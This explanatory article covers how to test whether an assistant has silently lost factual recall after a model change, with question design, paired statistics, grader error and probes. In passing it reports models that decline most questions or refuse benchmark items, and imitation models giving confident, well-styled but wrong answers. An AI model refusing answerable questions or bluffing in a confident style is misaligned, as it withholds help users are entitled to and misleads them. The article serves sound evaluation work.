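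Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, showed how style can mislead raters. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on ChatGPT's replies, which made the models much better at following instructions. About 70 crowd workers then compared the new models' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best model's replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

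Training the models on wide-ranging conversations did not improve their accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that the models answered without documents to consult, and sometimes lowered it. In one example, a model explained a machine-learning method in the same confident, well-organized style as ChatGPT but got the content completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that raters who lack expert knowledge or time to check may miss such errors.

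Training the models on about 6,000 examples written to resemble Natural Questions greatly improved their accuracy on that test. General conversations had taught them how to answer but had supplied little of the knowledge they needed.

Language models used as graders may have the same weakness. GPT-4's ratings in the 2023 study followed the same trends as the crowd workers'. Kaplan and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen model also received higher AlpacaEval ratings from a judge model without recalling more facts.

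Human and machine graders may agree because both miss the same errors. In *UniComp*, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 97% of a sample of replies, which shows that it can reproduce people's judgements but not that those judgements are factually correct. Graders judge facts more reliably when they can compare the reply with the correct answer. Li gave a Gemini model the correct answers for this purpose, and a manual audit put its error rate at 0.1–0.2%.

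## How to monitor fact recall

The most direct way to detect lost facts is to ask an assistant the same questions before and after a change and compare the answers one by one. This takes a few hundred to a few thousand questions, depending on how small a loss the tester wants to detect. Most of the work is finding questions with reliable answers and keeping everything except the assistant the same.

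### Choosing the questions

The rules that Cheng and colleagues used for the weights-only questions in FACTS also suit a monitor. Each question asks for a single fact and makes clear what kind of answer it needs. The answer is a short name, date or number, because a model could easily guess a yes or a no. The answer must also stay true over time, so a question about the US president must specify the year. Three people independently checked every question and answer. Cheng and colleagues dropped facts that the checkers could not find in Wikipedia, which most models have probably trained on.

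When a fact changes and the reference answer isn't updated, correct replies are scored as wrong. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes a correct reply that scored zero because the reference answer still gave Cleveland as Ohio's largest city.

The questions should cover several levels of fame, several subjects and every language that matters to users. Fame can be measured by Wikipedia page views or by how many other models answer the question correctly. Both are worth recording, because studies of compressed models that used different measures disagreed about whether compression harms recall of rare facts most. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) covers 42 topics from fields such as law, health and software, where people use assistants for work. Writing new questions for other languages, as *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025)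 did for Chinese, is better than translating English ones, which would favor facts familiar to English speakers. Scores in different languages aren't comparable, so each language needs its own baseline.

Public benchmarks are often too hard for monitoring fact recall. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open models had all failed, which helps to rank the best assistants. But an assistant that starts at 16% has few correct answers to lose, so a starting score near 60% is better for detecting losses. Keeping only the questions that the old version got right would bias the test toward finding losses, because every changed answer would count as one.

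Near-duplicate questions make a test set look larger than it is. Haas and colleagues found that 119 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded. A model that loses one of these dates may well lose many of them, so the questions don't count as 119 independent tests.

A tester should expect to discard many candidate questions. For *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) checked 690 items from PopQA, TriviaQA and two similar sets, along with rewordings and false alternatives that language models had written, and only 457 items passed.

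The finished question set should stay private, because a model that trains on published questions can learn their answers without getting better at recalling other facts. Testing a model through an online service can also leave the questions in the provider's logs, so it helps to hold some back for occasional use.

### Running the test

A complete check has six steps:

1. **Turn off outside help.** Switch off search, documents and memory of past chats, and start a new conversation for each question.
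2. **Fix the settings.** Use the same system prompt, question wording and sampling settings each time. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, for example, sets the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0 for most models that answer without a reasoning stage.
3. **Record a baseline.** Run a trusted version twice to see how many answers change by chance. For an open model, this can be a downloaded copy. For an online service, it has to be saved replies from an earlier date.
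4. **Test the changed version** on the same questions.
5. **Turn search and documents on** and ask the questions again.
6. **Run the compliance tests**, such as IFEval and XSTest, on both versions.

Testing recall in a new conversation matters because an earlier exchange can affect later answers. Dutta and colleagues studied 46 cases in which a small Llama model had accepted a user's false answer. The model then answered correctly 16 times with the conversation still in the prompt, and 42 times when they replaced the conversation with only the original question and a neutral acknowledgment.

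The main test has to run with search off, because search can hide almost any loss of recall. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models could use tools. Repeating the test with search on shows how much of the loss would reach users who have search. Both runs need the same questions, whereas FACTS uses a different set for each.

### Right, wrong and declined

Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own version of the test by Haas and colleagues, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch began telling models that wrong answers carried no penalty and asking for their "single best guess". The average share of questions declined by the models it retested then fell from 15% to under 1%.

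AA-Omniscience instead tells models to answer only if they are confident. A monitor can use both prompts. If the assistant gives fewer correct answers under its normal prompt but does as well as before when told to guess, it has become more cautious and has probably not lost the facts.

Counting every refusal as an error can badly distort a score. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that in tests by Vals AI, Claude Fable 5 scored 55.56% on the GPQA Diamond science questions when refusals counted as failures, and 93.18% when Claude Opus 4.8 retried the refused questions. The higher score includes answers from Opus, so testers should also record which model produced each answer.

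A combined score can hide a loss. Jackson and colleagues subtract wrong answers from right ones:

index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

The index is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so partly correct answers and declined questions count as zero. Suppose an assistant answers 60% of questions correctly, gets 30% wrong and declines 10%, for an index of 30. After a change, it answers 45% correctly, gets 15% wrong and declines 40%. The index is still 30, although the assistant gives a quarter fewer correct answers.

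The grading rules should also specify how precise an answer must be. Haas and colleagues accept a range for most numbers, about 1% either way for medium-sized quantities and 5% for very large ones, but require exact matches for small counts. A reply of 8,333 UN Volunteers now passes when the reference answer is 8,282. Replies that list several candidates without choosing one are graded as declined, so a model can't score by naming every possibility.

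### Comparing answers in pairs

Suppose the old version answers 1,200 of 2,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 1,100. The totals hide how many individual answers changed:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 1,050 | 150 lost |
| **Old version wrong** | 50 gained | 750 |

McNemar's test uses only the 200 questions whose result changed. If the change had done no net damage, about half of them would be losses and half gains. The test statistic is

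z = (lost − gained) / √(lost + gained) = 100 / √200 ≈ 7.1

If recall had not changed, z would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time, so a value of 7.1 is very strong evidence of a loss. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 3.6 to 6.4 percentage points.

A ratio of three losses to one gain is realistic. Sathyanarayanan and Xu report that each of their four-bit models lost three to seventeen times as many questions as it gained.

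With 200 questions and the same rates, the assistant would lose 15 answers and gain 5, which gives a z of 2.2. An exact version of the test, which suits small counts better, gives a p-value of 0.04. This is only modest evidence, and the test would detect a real loss of this size at the 5% level only about 60% of the time.

Comparing the two scores without pairing the questions is weaker still:

z = (0.60 − 0.55) / √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 200) ≈ 1.0

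A tester who used the unpaired formula would find no clear evidence of a loss. That formula treats the scores as if they came from two different sets of questions, so a difference in difficulty between the sets could explain the gap. In a paired test, both versions answer the same questions.

To choose the number of questions, let d be the smallest drop worth detecting and q the share of questions whose result is likely to change in either direction. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop,

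questions needed ≈ 7.8 × q / d²

If 10% of results change, detecting a five-point drop takes about 310 questions, a two-point drop about 1,950, and a one-point drop about 7,800. Running the trusted version twice gives a first estimate of the percentage of results that change.

Testing many groups of questions separately raises the risk of a false alarm. With ten independent groups and no real change, the chance that at least one crosses the 5% threshold is about 40%. Dutta and colleagues allow for this with Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of ten p-values with 0.05/10, the next smallest with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The 200-question result, with a p-value of 0.04, would not be significant if it were the smallest of ten.

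To show silent loss, a tester also needs evidence that compliance held. The tester can choose the largest acceptable change in advance, say three points, and check that the confidence interval for the change stays within that limit. This is better than relying on the absence of a significant drop, because a small test can miss a real one. If an assistant newly fails 20 of IFEval's 541 prompts and newly passes 18, its score falls by 0.4 points. The 90% interval, which is standard for this kind of test, runs from a fall of 2.2 points to a rise of 1.5. The tester could reasonably conclude that instruction-following held, but would need a similar result from a refusal test to show that compliance did.

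### Why famous facts give a false picture

Suppose half of the 2,000 questions are about famous facts and half are about rare ones. The table uses invented figures to divide the same 150 losses and 50 gains between the two groups.

| Questions | Score before | Score after | Lost | Gained | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 famous facts | 90% | 87.5% | 45 | 20 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 rare facts | 30% | 22.5% | 105 | 30 | 6.5 |
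| All 2,000 | 60% | 55% | 150 | 50 | 7.1 |

A test of only famous facts would show a drop of 2.5 points, half the drop on the full set and a third of the drop on rare facts. If it had just 200 questions, z would be about 1.4, and the tester would probably conclude that nothing had changed.

In this example, the assistant loses 5% of the famous facts it knew and 35% of the rare ones. This sevenfold difference is in line with Sathyanarayanan and Xu's report that four-bit rounding removed facts six to eight times as often when no other model knew them as when all the others did.

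Existing benchmarks can show the same contrast. In their study of models with lookup tables, Han and colleagues emptied the table in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Its score fell by 27% on PopQA, which includes many rare facts (from 36.3 to 26.6), and by 11% on TriviaQA (from 82.3 to 73.4). On MMLU, the multiple-choice test, it fell only from 86.8 to 85.9.

### Finding out what happened to a lost answer

An answer marked wrong doesn't show that the model has lost the fact, so the tester should first read the reply and check the reference answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent errors into mistakes by the model, correct answers that the grader rejected, and faulty questions or reference answers. Only the model's mistakes need further investigation.

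The tester can then put each remaining question through a series of easier tests:

| Test | What a correct answer suggests |
|---|---|
| Ask the same open question again | The failure was partly chance |
| Reword the question | Recall depends on the wording |
| Add a few worked examples | The form of the reply had changed |
| Take ten sampled answers | The right answer has become less likely |
| Offer four options | The model can recognize the answer but not produce it |
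| None of these succeeds | The fact may be erased |

Worked examples help most when the only problem with a reply was wordiness or the wrong format, as with the medical Llama model. The examples must not contain the answer or any close hint. If the assistant recalls a fact at a later stage of testing, this suggests it had trouble accessing the fact earlier. If the assistant can reason before answering, it is also useful to test it with a longer reasoning allowance, since some facts appear only after extra reasoning.

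Some of these recoveries will be luck. If 100 questions reach the multiple-choice stage and the model answers 40 correctly, the estimated share it recognizes, after allowing for guessing, is

(0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 20%

The model therefore probably recognized about 20 of the answers and guessed the other 20 correctly. Asking each question three times, with different wrong options and the options in a new order, cuts the chance of guessing right every time to about 1.6%. Repeated sampling also needs a control, because the original model, given ten attempts, will answer some of the questions it had failed.

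The baseline also includes lucky guesses. Dutta and colleagues counted a fact as known only if the model correctly answered both the original question and an independent rewording. A later failure is then stronger evidence that the model has lost the fact, but few questions qualify. Their eight small models passed on between 1.5% and 20.9% of 1,500 questions. The rule therefore works best for diagnosing individual facts, and the main score should still use every question.

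### Looking inside the model

With access to the model's internal activity, a tester can also train a probe, a small classifier that estimates whether an answer is correct. The model reads a question followed by a proposed answer, and the tester records its activations at one layer as a list of numbers, h. A simple probe then computes

estimated chance that the answer is correct = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

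The tester trains the weights w and the constant b on questions with correct and incorrect answers, then applies the probe to other questions. If the probe scores the queen's real birth date above several plausible wrong dates, the model's activity may contain information about the fact even though the assistant replies with the wrong date.

This can reveal knowledge that question-based tests miss. For example, a classifier trained by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues revealed knowledge of answers that a model never produced.

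A probe can also succeed for the wrong reasons. If the false answers in its training data are obviously the wrong type, such as a city in place of a date, it may learn to recognize types instead of facts. The false answers therefore need to be as plausible as the true ones. The test facts also must not appear in the training data.

A probe's failure is also ambiguous, because fine-tuning or pruning can shift the activations so much that a probe trained on the old version no longer works, even though the facts are still there. A tester should train a new probe on the changed version and check it on facts that version still recalls. Dutta and colleagues, who tested only replies, caution that identifying a fact inside a model requires separate evidence. Most users of online services have no access to the activations.

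### Public benchmarks in 2026

Public benchmarks can't replace a private set, but they show how well leading assistants recall facts. The table gives recent results from three of them. FACTS also includes a test with questions about images.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Recall without tools | 1,000 | Gemini 3 Pro: 72.1% (December 2025) |
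| FACTS Parametric | Recall without tools | 2,104 | Gemini 3 Pro: 76.4% (December 2025) |
| FACTS Search | Answers found with a search tool | 1,884 | Gemini 3 Pro: 83.8% (December 2025) |
| FACTS Grounding | Long answers based on a supplied document | Not given | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 74.2% (December 2025) |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recall without tools, with a penalty for wrong answers | 3,000 | Claude Fable 5.2: 79% right, net score 67 (late 2026) |

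The SimpleQA Verified result comes from Google DeepMind (2025), which reported 54.5% for the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

AA-Omniscience shows how quickly recall has improved. When Jackson and colleagues introduced the test in November 2025, the highest accuracy was 39% and the highest index was 4.8. When Artificial Analysis revised it in October 2026, the best results listed for the original version were an accuracy of 67% and an index of 44. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, and most models now score lower, so results from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

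Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also reports a hallucination rate. Of the questions a model didn't get right, this is the share it answered wrongly instead of partially answering or declining. Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy and net score imply that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Two Gemini 4 models had the lowest rate, 4%, but the small model LFM3-1.7B came third with 8%. A model can get a low rate by declining most questions, so the rate alone is a poor measure of recall.

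These benchmarks have three main weaknesses:

- **Leaked questions.** Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct trained on SimpleQA Verified. Artificial Analysis compared public and private questions across 86 models when it launched the revised AA-Omniscience and found an average difference of only 0.2 points. But the new public questions had had little time to leak, and an average can hide one contaminated model.
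- **Wrong reference answers.** In one stage of cleaning SimpleQA, Haas and colleagues removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions (12%) because they were ambiguous or their sources conflicted.
- **Grader error.** Calderon and colleagues had two language models grade the same 4,160 replies, and they agreed on 98.2%. Most disagreements involved partial or unclear answers. Agreement doesn't rule out shared mistakes, however.

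A paired comparison reduces some of these problems. If the reference answer is wrong and the assistant's reply stays the same, both versions get the same mark. Random grading errors tend to produce similar numbers of false losses and false gains. If the grader misjudged 1% of replies in each run, the example with 2,000 questions might have 170 losses and 70 gains. The z would fall from 7.1 to 6.5, which is still a clear result.

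Consistent grading errors, such as marking wordy answers wrong, are more dangerous because they can look like a loss of recall. Changing the grader between runs can also move scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grader models in August and saw scores rise slightly, which it attributed to more robust grading. Testers should save every reply so they can regrade the old and new versions with the same grader.

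### Scoring form and fact in the same reply

A monitor can add a formatting instruction to each factual question and score the reply separately for following the instruction and for factual accuracy. This identifies replies that follow the instruction but are factually wrong.

Mittal tested this approach on three models. Adding a TriviaQA question to an IFEval prompt lowered compliance by 3.9 points for o4-mini, 6.3 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.1 for Llama-3.3-70B. Harder or longer additions lowered it by up to 19.5 points. Models failed most often on instructions to do something at the end of a reply, and nearly always obeyed bans on commas or particular words. A monitor that used only bans would therefore overstate compliance.

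In another version, Mittal put the instruction under a prominent heading and added a reminder at the end. Compliance rose to 90–100%. But this version also left out the original IFEval writing task, which gave the model less to do, so the reminder may not account for the whole increase.

Formatting instructions barely affected recall but reduced maths accuracy more. On single problems, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 85.9%. Mittal highlights a fall from 93% to 27%, but that comparison exaggerates the effect of formatting because the 93% came from single problems and the 27% from three problems at once.

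KCIF, Murthy and colleagues' benchmark of answer-changing instructions, also includes distracting instructions that shouldn't affect the answer, such as changing the case of a number. These still caused errors. Some questions should therefore have no formatting instruction, so that a loss of recall can be told apart from trouble combining two tasks. Neither study tested refusals or compared a model before and after a change.

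### What a recall monitor will miss

Short factual questions don't test reasoning or maths, which need separate tests. An assistant can recall the right drug doses and still add them up wrongly, and a model that loses its maths ability may keep most of its facts.

Accurate recall also doesn't guarantee faithful use of a document. On FACTS, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on recall but 5 points lower on answers based on supplied documents. An operator who switched to the newer model and checked only recall would have missed the decline.

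Long answers may contain errors that short ones don't. Wei and colleagues leave open whether better accuracy on short questions carries over to replies with dozens of claims. A monitor can sample long replies and check each claim, but this takes much more work and gives less precise results.

A random set of questions will almost never catch a single altered fact, so critical facts need their own questions. The monitor should reach the assistant by the same route as its users, because a test through the API can miss a fault in the app that customers use. It should also run often enough to catch the shortest fault that matters, since a weekly test can miss one that lasts two days. If the monitor finds a loss, the result won't identify the cause, which could be new weights, a rewritten system prompt or a software error.
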